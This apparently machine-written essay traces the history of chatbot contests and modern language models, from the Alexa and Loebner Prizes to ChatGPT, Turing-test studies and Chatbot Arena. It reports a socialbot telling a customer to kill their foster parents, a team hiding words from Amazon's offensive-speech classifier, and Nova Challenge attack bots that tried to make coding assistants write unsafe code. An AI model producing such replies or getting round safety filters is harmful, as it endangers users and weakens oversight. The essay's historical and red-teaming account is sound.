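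Some of the improvement came from using the earlier conversation to predict the user's next words. After "Alexa, I love", "The Godfather" is more likely if the user has been discussing films, and "The Beatles" if she has been discussing music. Using this context reduced word errors by up to 6 per cent and errors on topic words by 10 to 15 per cent.

Neural programs were very sensitive to the speech recognition errors that remained. In *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2020) tested TransferTransfo, Hugging Face's entry in ConvAI2. They trained it on typed conversations, then had people read 80 other conversations aloud and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. The program had to pick the real next reply from five candidates. On conversations about common subjects, it was right 76.3 per cent of the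 time with the original text and 65.6 per cent with the recogniser's transcript.

In one example, a user said that something cost "like $110 million" and that this was a ton of money. The speech recogniser produced "hungry and 10 medium" and "a tongue off money", and the program replied by wondering whether she could eat the food.

The researchers also added simulated errors to a larger set of typed conversations. Accuracy fell from 73.7 to 66.6 per cent with one word in ten wrong, and to 60.0 per cent with three in ten wrong. Removing the punctuation, which recognisers do not normally supply, lowered accuracy by four points. Training the program on text with simulated errors helped very little. On the real recordings, the best retrained version reached 67.2 per cent, and people who rated the replies found little difference between the versions.

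This test was harder than a real conversation in one respect, because the program received only the user's last remark and could not use earlier turns to work out that "hungry and 10 medium" was probably a price.

Evidence from customers that mishearing held dialogue back is weaker. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), which describes the Montreal team's MILABOT, reported that the speech recogniser's confidence correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.09) with users' scores. Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, and users were clearly frustrated in conversations with very many errors, but mishearing does not seem to have decided most ratings. It did not decide the outcome of most Communicator calls either, and it cannot explain slow progress in the Loebner Prize, where everybody typed.

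### Slow replies

Commercial voice assistants took about 0.8 to 3.1 seconds to answer, according to measurements cited in *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022). A socialbot had to understand the user, produce several competing replies and choose between them in a similar time. Neural generation was a particular problem because the model produces a reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it.

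For the 2021 contest, Amazon cut its GPT-2 generator's average reply time from 708 to 154 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues explain that the faster version reused earlier calculations instead of repeating them for each new token (a word or part of one), and removed redundant steps. In the timing test, the model received only the last 64 tokens of the conversation, a few sentences at most. Amazon planned to use the time saved to offer larger models.

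Larger models quickly cancelled out such gains in speed. The CASPR socialbot team added a neural generator and other neural modules in late March 2021. According to *CASPR* (2021), these improved the quality of conversation, but replies became slower and conversations shorter. The team also found that ratings were lower when delays were longer. It had changed several things at once, so delay may not have been the only cause.

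By 2023 Amazon's toolkit could host models of up to 640 gigabytes, 160 times larger than before. When more customers arrived, the system had to start extra copies of a model, and at first loading one could take hours. Amazon therefore had to keep many spare copies running until it found a way to cut the loading time to minutes. To decide when a model needed more copies, it used this formula:

utilisation = (seconds per reply × requests per minute) ÷ (copies × 60) × 100%

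Here "seconds per reply" is the 90th percentile, so nine in ten replies are faster. Suppose a model takes 2 seconds, receives 450 requests a minute and has 20 copies running. Utilisation is (450 × 2) ÷ (20 × 60), or 75 per cent. If a better model takes 4 seconds, utilisation rises to 150 per cent, and the socialbot needs twice as many copies to serve the same customers. The copies also needed graphics processors, which were sometimes unavailable.

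The teams found clever ways to hide the delay. GauchoChat and CharmBana, from the University of Illinois, started with a quick remark and let a large model write the rest while Alexa was speaking. While Chirpy Cardinal was talking and the user was thinking, it predicted several likely answers and had a large model, Falcon 40B, prepare a response to each. For example, after asking whether a user liked Casablanca, it could have replies to "yes" and "no" ready before she spoke. If she said something unexpected, a smaller and faster model answered.

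Johnston and colleagues call delay a constant challenge for every socialbot, and the problem has continued since the contest ended. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports slow responses in 143 (23 per cent) of 621 cases where people were dissatisfied with voice models, though their comments usually expressed only mild frustration.

People will put up with long waits if the conversation is good enough. Huang and colleagues built EchoPal, a system in which a person typed the replies that an Amazon Echo read aloud. The typist had up to 25 seconds for each reply and could only read a transcript of what the user said. Even so, the eight pairs of participants rated these conversations better in some respects than those with automated socialbots. The study is very small, but it suggests that speed mattered less than sensible replies.

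### Scores that favoured scripts

Most customers talked to a socialbot once or twice, for a couple of minutes. A well-written conversation about films could earn five stars in that time, and the ability to discuss many other subjects would rarely come up. Teams needed good ratings by the end of the semifinals, so it was risky to choose a method that might eventually work for every subject but made more mistakes at first.

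Teams responded to this incentive in the 2023 contest. Johnston and colleagues report that after the semifinals began, teams shifted their attention from "chasing user satisfaction" to the design of their systems. In the final fourteen days, when ratings counted towards a place in the finals, the teams went back to pleasing users.

A small study from 2018 suggests what an average rating could miss. The socialbot Iris tried to predict which subject each user would like to discuss next. Khatri and colleagues give these ratings:

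| | New users | Returning users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal suggestions | 3.22 (2,161 ratings) | 4.02 (360) | 3.33 |
| Without | 3.65 (178) | 2.80 (52) | 3.46 |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. Returning users gave much higher ratings when Iris made personal suggestions, but new users gave lower ones, and there were far more new users. A team that looked only at its overall average would have removed the feature. The group without suggestions was small, and Khatri and colleagues do not say whether Iris assigned users to the groups at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

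Entrants also had trouble deciding what to aim for. *Athena* (2020) described the lack of clear criteria for a good response as "a primary source of difficulty". In several reports, Amazon's scientists similarly attributed much of the progress in speech and image recognition to researchers being able to check answers objectively, which also made it possible to collect large amounts of labelled data. This is probably the participants' most useful observation about when a shared task speeds up a field. Communicator's researchers could check bookings in this way, and its systems improved within two years.

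There is a good case that the scoring was not to blame. Scripts mostly won because they gave better conversations than the neural generators of the time, and scoring the generators higher would not have made them coherent. The contest also left room for newer methods. Chi and colleagues combined hand-written dialogue with neural generation and came second in 2021, and Amazon could put a team in the finals partly for scientific merit.

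The case against the scoring is stronger for the later contests. By 2020, as Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge, chatbots that relied entirely on neural networks were performing well in text. Scripts still had an advantage in the Alexa Prize for about three more years. Speech and delay partly explain this, but teams with good scripts also had little reason to give them up. When Emora and Alquist cut back on theirs in 2021, customers' ratings fell.

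The Loebner Prize had a worse form of the same weakness, since a few jokes could win it. Loebner did not think poor winners were a problem. In *Why a Loebner Prize* he wrote that "their inadequacies are incentives for others to enter the contest". Others did enter, but mostly with longer lists of prepared replies. Even Communicator's satisfaction scores could reward the wrong thing, as when callers preferred a system that could not book hotels.

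### Conversations that stayed with the team

Under Amazon's 2023 rules, a team could share its customers' conversations only among its own students and their adviser. The team could use them only to develop and run its socialbot, and could not include them in its papers. It had to return or destroy every copy, summary and excerpt if Amazon asked or if it stopped working on the socialbot. A student who left the university had to do so immediately.

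Communicator's researchers pooled their calls, and other researchers later reused them. Nobody outside Amazon could reuse the Alexa Prize conversations, which were far more numerous. The rules also made the teams' results hard to check. Each team had to publish enough detail for others to replicate its work, but if a program had learned from customers' ratings, outsiders who rebuilt it would not have those ratings to train it on.

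Some teams built on earlier work. The same rules let any team reuse designs that earlier teams had published, and returning teams could keep their old software if the people who wrote it gave permission. In 2020, Stanford's students trained a classifier on examples from Gunrock's conversations. They later released the code of their own socialbot, according to Stanford NLP's *Welcome to Chirpy Cardinal*.

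Amazon also shared some of the data it had collected. It built the generator it gave every team in 2021 using conversations with the five best socialbots from January to May 2020, leaving out some based on users' ratings. That generator helped the 2021 contest start strongly. For everyone else, Amazon published Topical-Chat, a collection of more than 10,000 typed conversations between people. Topical-Chat was useful, but its turns averaged about 19 words or word parts, so a program could learn little from it about handling customers' very short replies, such as "yeah".

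The restrictions probably hindered outside researchers more than the competitors. They do not explain the slow progress in the Loebner Prize, since anyone could study its transcripts and ALICE's language was free. Hutchens used the old transcripts to write a better imitation of a conversation, not to find a new method.

### "Kill your foster parents"

The Reuters article *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018) reported that a socialbot said those words to an Alexa customer in 2017, quoting a Reddit post without its context. The customer called the experience "a whole new level of creepy" in a harsh review. Students at Heriot-Watt University found that their socialbot became nasty when they trained it on Reddit comments. They added safeguards, but it still recited Wikipedia's entry on masturbation to a customer. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, occasionally ordered his staff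 to shut a socialbot down.

These incidents gave teams a reason to prefer scripts, because a person can check a written line before any customer hears it. They also led to filters, which sometimes removed harmless replies. The Athena team had to hide the words "king", "president" and "saturated" from Amazon's classifier for offensive speech because it kept flagging them. In 2018 Khatri and colleagues found that adding words like "ugly" and "devil" to a list of forbidden words caused false alarms, while leaving them off let offensive remarks through.

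Better classifiers still flagged harmless replies. In 2023 the Alquist team had a language model play an abusive user and recorded how several chatbots answered. Automatic classifiers marked 10 to 20 per cent of the chatbots' replies as potentially unsafe, but about a third of those were false alarms. A filter based on these classifiers would have wrongly blocked 3 to 7 per cent of all replies. Ordinary customers are more polite, so this share should be lower in most conversations.

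Amazon was also worried about privacy. Dastin reports that in July 2018 a hacker in China compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of one socialbot's conversations, though without users' names. Amazon disabled the socialbot and made the students rebuild it. Incidents like this help explain why the company controlled the data so tightly.

But Amazon accepted more risk than a cautious company would have. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that Amazon was willing to make mistakes in public if that helped Alexa learn faster, and the three finalists of 2018 had 1.7 million conversations with customers between August and November. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, admitted that "we are mostly reacting at this stage". The socialbots were still free to discuss nearly everything people normally chat about, such as films, pets and their weekends, and they struggled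 with those topics too. This explanation also applies only to the Alexa Prize, because Communicator's callers wanted to book flights and Loebner's entrants could be as rude as the judges would tolerate.

### Twenty minutes at 4.0

Amazon does not appear to have published any human results on the test that a socialbot had to pass to win its $1 million grant, so it is unknown whether a person could have passed. Its reports on the 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023 contests include no such results.

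The Alexa Prize could fairly easily have included a human comparison. A person could have typed replies for Alexa's voice to read out, and the judges could have scored these conversations and the socialbots' without knowing which were which. EchoPal came close to this, but its participants were not Amazon's judges, and its typists worked under severe time pressure. The Loebner Prize, for all its faults, had people at some of the terminals in its traditional contests, so anyone could see how far behind them the programs were.

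A human might well have failed the Alexa Prize challenge. In the 2018 finals the judges could cut a conversation short, and twenty minutes is a long time to listen to two strangers discuss popular topics. Some judges may also be reluctant to give top marks to somebody else's conversation. Emora's score of 3.81 in 2020 was close to human level if people would have averaged 3.9, but well below it if they would have averaged 4.8.

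Writing about how to design such contests relies mostly on examples rather than measurements of which prizes worked. Shieber told Science (2015) that a competition should ask for something "qualitatively beyond the current level of AI", but not so far beyond that it resembles a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day. In a text for the OECD, the computer scientist Anthony Cohn applies a similar principle from Shieber's later work and concludes that the full Turing test was too hard to be a reasonable target.

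It is also hard to know in advance how far away a target is. Cohn's example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous word such as a pronoun refers to, much as Dennett had wanted the Loebner Prize to do. Its designers tried to make sure that statistics from large collections of text would not be enough to solve it, but programs that relied on such statistics did far better than expected.

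By these standards, both of Loebner's targets were bad, because the $100,000 prize was out of reach and the yearly prize required no progress. Communicator's target was much better, because its systems could complete many bookings from the start but still had obvious room for improvement.

The Alexa Prize falls somewhere in between. Its target cannot have been absurdly distant, since Emora came close to the required score. The teams also had daily ratings to improve, so they did not depend on the grand prize for motivation. The lack of a human baseline makes it hard to judge how much they achieved, but there is little sign that it slowed them down.

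### Which explanations have the best evidence?

Open-ended dialogue advanced slowly mainly because language models were weak. Only this explains the slow progress in both the Loebner Prize and the early Alexa Prize, and it also explains why competitive socialbots without scripts appeared only in 2023. The Loebner Prize serves as a rough control. Its programs faced no speech recognition errors or corporate filters, and their developers could study old transcripts, but the programs did not learn to converse freely either.

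Speech recognition errors and slow replies come second among the causes. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of recognition errors directly, and several teams saw ratings fall as replies slowed. Delay is also one of the better explanations for the disappointing ratings of 2023, since it got worse as the models improved. But these problems were specific to spoken systems, and nobody has measured how much higher the ratings would have been without them.

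Scoring is a close third among the reasons for the slow progress. It affected all three efforts, and there is good evidence that it changed what Alexa Prize teams worked on. But there is no example of a better method losing because of the scoring, at least before 2020, because no better method existed then.

A badly chosen target is a convincing explanation for slow progress in the Loebner Prize but a doubtful one for the Alexa Prize. Data restrictions are a weaker explanation still, because Amazon gave its teams much of the benefit of earlier conversations. Amazon's caution has the least support. Socialbots did give harmful replies, but no published comparison shows that socialbots with looser filters held better conversations.

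## What made free conversation with machines possible, and what did it owe to the competitions?

Between 2020 and 2022, research at Google, Facebook and OpenAI produced the language models that the contests had lacked. Google built a chatbot called Meena, Facebook followed with BlenderBot, Google trained a much larger model called LaMDA, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of them was entered in the Loebner Prize or the Alexa Prize.

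### Meena and the next word

At the start of 2020, the best-known chatbots, including Mitsuku and Gunrock, still combined many hand-built parts. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a single neural network could do better if they made it bigger. They gathered public conversations from social media and treated each message as a reply to as many as seven messages before it. This gave them 867 million examples containing 40 billion words. Their network, Meena, had 2.6 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and trained for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores.

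Its training task was to predict the next piece of a word, much as MegaHAL had predicted the next word in the 1990s, but with far more of the conversation to go on. The standard measure of success at this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Meena's perplexity was 10.2, so its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely pieces.

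Crowd workers judged each reply in two steps. They first decided whether it was sensible, meaning completely reasonable in context, and failed it if it was confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it passed, they decided whether it was also specific to what the other person had said. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

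To show why replies should be specific as well as sensible, the researchers made a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70 per cent of its replies sensible and none specific, so its score, the average of the two percentages, was 35.

In the main comparison, people chatted with each system about whatever they liked, usually for 14 to 28 turns. The figures are percentages, and a dash marks scores the researchers report only in charts.

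| | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 75 | 86 |
| Meena, full version | – | – | 79 |
| Meena, basic version | – | – | 72 |
| Mitsuku | 72 | 40 | 56 |
| Cleverbot | 68 | 45 | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 57 | 39 | 48 |
| XiaoIce | 45 | 17 | 31 |

The full version chose its words more carefully than the basic one and had a rule against repeating itself.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Meena's rivals. Adiwardana and colleagues used the free website version of Mitsuku, not the version that competed for the Loebner Prize. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, ran in a reduced form, and most of the volunteers shared one account, which disrupted the profile it keeps of each user. Google also had to write its own code for choosing DialoGPT's words. People knew which system they were talking to, since some opened with "Hi Meena!" These faults may have lowered the rivals' scores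 by several points, but they probably don't account for Meena's 23-point lead.

People often just say "ok" to each other, so a program that always said something specific could score higher than the human 86 and still be exhausting to talk to.

The most useful result was that perplexity explained 93 per cent of the variation in conversation scores across versions of Meena. Google's researchers could therefore get a good idea of whether a new version conversed better before anyone had talked to it, whereas an Alexa Prize team needed well over a thousand rated conversations with each version to confirm an improvement of a tenth of a star.

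### Teaching a model to converse

Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook agreed that size helped, but thought that what a model learned last mattered too. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), they first trained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on about 460,000 remarks from conversations between paid workers, in which strangers got to know each other, or one person comforted another or explained a subject.

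The team showed people a conversation with BlenderBot and one with Meena and asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. BlenderBot won 75 per cent of these comparisons. *LEGOEval* (2021) repeated the test with 114 judgements and got 72 per cent.

A simple minimum length for replies made a large difference. People compared conversations that BlenderBot held with itself, and they preferred the version that had to write at least 20 word pieces per reply to the unrestricted version by 83 to 17.

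BlenderBot also did almost as well as people, with judges preferring its conversations to those between Google employees in 49 per cent of comparisons. Roller and colleagues did not think this meant much. The conversations lasted only 14 turns, and the model could take in only the last 128 word pieces. Judges who read one conversation at a time also won't notice that the model used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, while people used it six times.

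*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) classifies the Meena conversations and raises a broader objection, that they are mostly small talk, with little of the arguing, planning or complaining that people do in real life. Strangers who are asked to chat about anything tend to make small talk. The same objection applies to much of the Alexa Prize.

Google's next model, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters and learned from 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe fine-tuning it on 6,400 conversations in which crowd workers had labelled the replies. They added a label for interesting replies because a reply can be sensible and specific but still dull, such as telling someone who asks how to throw a ball to pick it up and throw it. They also let LaMDA look things up and use a calculator.

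| Percentage of replies | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 |

The small fine-tuned model beat a model 68 times its size without this training. Some of that advantage is to be expected, because the fine-tuning trained the models to produce responses that would get the same labels used to score the test. But the result suggests that a model that has learned a great deal about language can still need training to converse well.

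### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained to continue text from the internet. A person who asks a question wants an answer, but a plausible continuation may be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a three-step method for dealing with this.

1. Contractors wrote good responses to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
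2. The model wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its responses, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the numbers for two responses imply a probability that a person will prefer the first:

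probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, a person should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

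As early as 2017, some Alexa Prize teams had also used reinforcement learning on people's judgements, but they had only one rating per conversation. OpenAI's contractors compared responses to the same request, so it was clear what they were judging. The 2017 systems often had no good response to choose, whereas OpenAI started from a model that could already write one some of the time, and reinforcement learning could then make good responses more common.

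ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used much the same method but added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users, as Tech.eu reported that month in "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman". "DevDay 2026 Recap" (OpenAI, September 2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion.

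It is a little odd that this system brought free conversation to the public, since only 8.4 per cent of the requests in the ranking data were for chat, while nearly half were for the model to write something. The Alexa Prize had kept social chat apart from useful tasks, but a model that could follow almost any instruction could also chat.

### What the competitions contributed

There is almost no evidence that any of the training data came from the three efforts. Meena learned from social media and BlenderBot from Reddit. Half of LaMDA's data came from public forums, and the rest from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. InstructGPT learned from requests typed by customers and examples written by contractors. Communicator's calls, the Loebner transcripts and the Alexa Prize conversations do not appear among these listed sources, and Amazon's rules kept other companies from getting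 the Alexa Prize conversations. One of BlenderBot's four fine-tuning datasets came from a different contest, ConvAI2.

OpenAI has not published a full list of ChatGPT's training data. The web text it was trained on could include public material from the contests, but no one can show that this material made a difference.

The best candidate is Topical-Chat. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues designed it so that two people could discuss facts from eight broad subjects without one having to play the teacher (*Topical-Chat*, 2023). Other researchers did use it. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), which describes a later round of the challenge that began with Pittsburgh bus calls, took its test conversations from Topical-Chat and called it the largest collection of its kind. Topical-Chat had 248,014 remarks, while Meena had about 3,500 times as many training examples.

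Google and Facebook also did not use the contests' software (CoBot, Galaxy-II and AIML). Google built Meena and LaMDA with its own toolkits, Tensor2Tensor and Lingvo, and Facebook used Fairseq and ParlAI.

There is better evidence that the competitions influenced evaluation. Adiwardana and colleagues took some of the opening lines for one of their tests from Loebner transcripts of 2014 to 2018. They also argue for scoring specificity partly because, as Venkatesh and colleagues point out, entrants in Turing test contests avoid detection by being vague. The Loebner Prize therefore helped shape how Google judged Meena, though partly as a bad example. Thoppilan and colleagues mention the combined score that Amazon devised in 2017 but prefer to keep their own measures separate. Roller and colleagues cite no Alexa Prize paper.

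The competitions also have a faint link to ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to earlier work on summarising text, which they say was influenced by studies that used human feedback in other areas. Their list of these studies includes a 2019 paper by Yi and colleagues, from Amazon's Alexa group. But the list has about ten papers, on subjects from translation to story writing, and the field would have developed much the same without any one of them.

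The influence of people is harder to trace than that of data, though it may have been greater. Adiwardana and colleagues thank Steve Worswick, who wrote Mitsuku, Dilek Hakkani-Tür of Amazon, and Abigail See of the Chirpy Cardinal team for comments on their paper about Meena. They also cite work by Ari Holtzman on why neural networks write badly when they choose words at random from the whole vocabulary. Limiting Meena to the 40 most likely word pieces helped to raise its score from 72 to 74. Holtzman had been on the team behind Sounding Board, the first Alexa Prize winner, and the team's leader, Hao Fang, later worked at Microsoft. Students like these would probably have gone into dialogue research without Amazon's money, but the contest gave them unusual experience with real users.

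Influence in the other direction is much easier to document, since the socialbots of 2023 ran on models such as BlenderBot and Vicuna.

### Turing tests since 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the format of the later Loebner Prize contests. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online.

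Some models received only a short explanation of the test. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. The study later appeared in a scientific journal. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a repeat with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. The figures show how often judges picked the program as the human, and a dash means there is no result.

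| Program | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

A judge who can't tell a program from a person should pick the program as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time, so it seemed human to them more often than the actual people did. Judges given three times as long still couldn't reliably tell GPT-4.5 from a person, although they found ELIZA easier to spot.

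The persona clearly matters, as it did in 1991, when Joseph Weintraub's "whimsical conversation" excused irrelevant answers. A shy young person has an excuse for being brief and not knowing things. Judges tended to think a partner was human if it made typing mistakes or lacked knowledge. The same assumption led some judges to take Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert, for a machine. But a persona alone can't explain the results, because judges could ask these models anything and still get a relevant reply.

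According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. A Finnish experiment offers some evidence against this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the human players' rules and had it write its own instructions for passing as a person. They expected it to fail, partly because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, especially casual Finnish.

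The language model passed the test. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They did better with questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models.

The Finnish result is less precise than it sounds. The researchers counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, which is easier to achieve in a small study. With 33 decided games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds. The software also helped the model by instructing it to match the length of the human's answer.

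In some studies, people can still identify the machines. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and the models passed as human only some of the time. People also still disagree about what passing would prove. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think the models have passed and are intelligent, people who accept only the first claim, and people who accept neither. For the history of dialogue, it is enough that programs can now keep up an unrestricted typed conversation well enough that many people can't identify them, which no Loebner entrant came close to doing.

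### Talking aloud

Free conversation by speech took longer to achieve. ChatGPT's original voice mode used the same chain as the socialbots, with one model to transcribe the user's speech, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, long enough to make people wonder whether the system had picked up their speech.

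GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, takes in and produces sound with a single network. OpenAI reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds, similar to a person's. A model like this can also pick up a sigh or a sarcastic tone, which are lost when a recogniser turns speech into text. Amazon announced its own speech model, Nova Sonic, in April 2025 and reported an average delay of 1.09 seconds.

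These are the companies' own measurements, and everyday use is less smooth. But the complaints about delay in *Putting HUMANS first* are mild, which suggests that delay now annoys users without preventing conversation.

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant based on large language models. It is the obvious successor to the socialbots because it can chat as well as carry out tasks. But the socialbot contest had already ended, so Alexa+ has no finals score to compare with Emora's 3.81.

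### Ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena, which researchers in Berkeley opened in 2023, became the best-known public contest between conversational models. A visitor types a message, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, using the same kind of formula as OpenAI's reward model but on a different scale:

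probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Suppose A wins 128 of 200 votes against B, ignoring ties. If these were the only votes, the gap between their ratings would be

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(128 ÷ 72) = 100

If B's rating is 1,300, A's is 1,400. If a third model, C, has a rating of 1,200, the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without trying every pair. But with only 200 votes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 50 to 150 points.

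As with Amazon's sign test, a voter's generosity doesn't affect the result. But the votes record what people like at a glance, and many of them are about requests for help rather than conversation.

More seriously, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 openly available models had together received about 30 per cent. A company with more of this data can train its models to suit the voters.

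The Arena's operators disputed some of these figures and said that testing before release was open to everyone. But Meta's published rank had already been misleading. An experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place, while the version people could download ranked far lower.

### From small talk to secure code

Amazon did not hold a sixth socialbot contest. Its next competition for universities was the Nova AI Challenge, whose first round was about writing secure software. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes five teams that built coding assistants and five that built programs to attack them. The attacking programs held conversations of several turns with the assistants and tried to get them to produce unsafe code or help with something malicious.

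According to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the organisers thought the rivalry between universities and the chance to work with live data had attracted students to the Alexa Prize, so they kept both. Each team's unpredictable partner was now another team's program instead of an Alexa customer.

The scoring was quite different. According to UC Santa Barbara, software and human experts checked the assistants' responses for malicious content, and the organisers also scored the variety of the attacks and whether the assistants' code still worked, so an assistant could not win by refusing every request. Experts can disagree about whether a piece of code is dangerous, but they have much more evidence to judge by than someone giving a star rating to a chat about films.

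At least one team made the same move as Amazon. CTU (2025) announced that the Czech group behind Alquist, the 2021 socialbot winner, would compete as AlquistCoder.

Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second round offered up to ten teams $250,000 each, plus $700,000 in prizes. The contest was due to run from December 2025 to October 2026. The University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* describes the new task as building agents that can handle multi-step software projects while staying secure and reliable.
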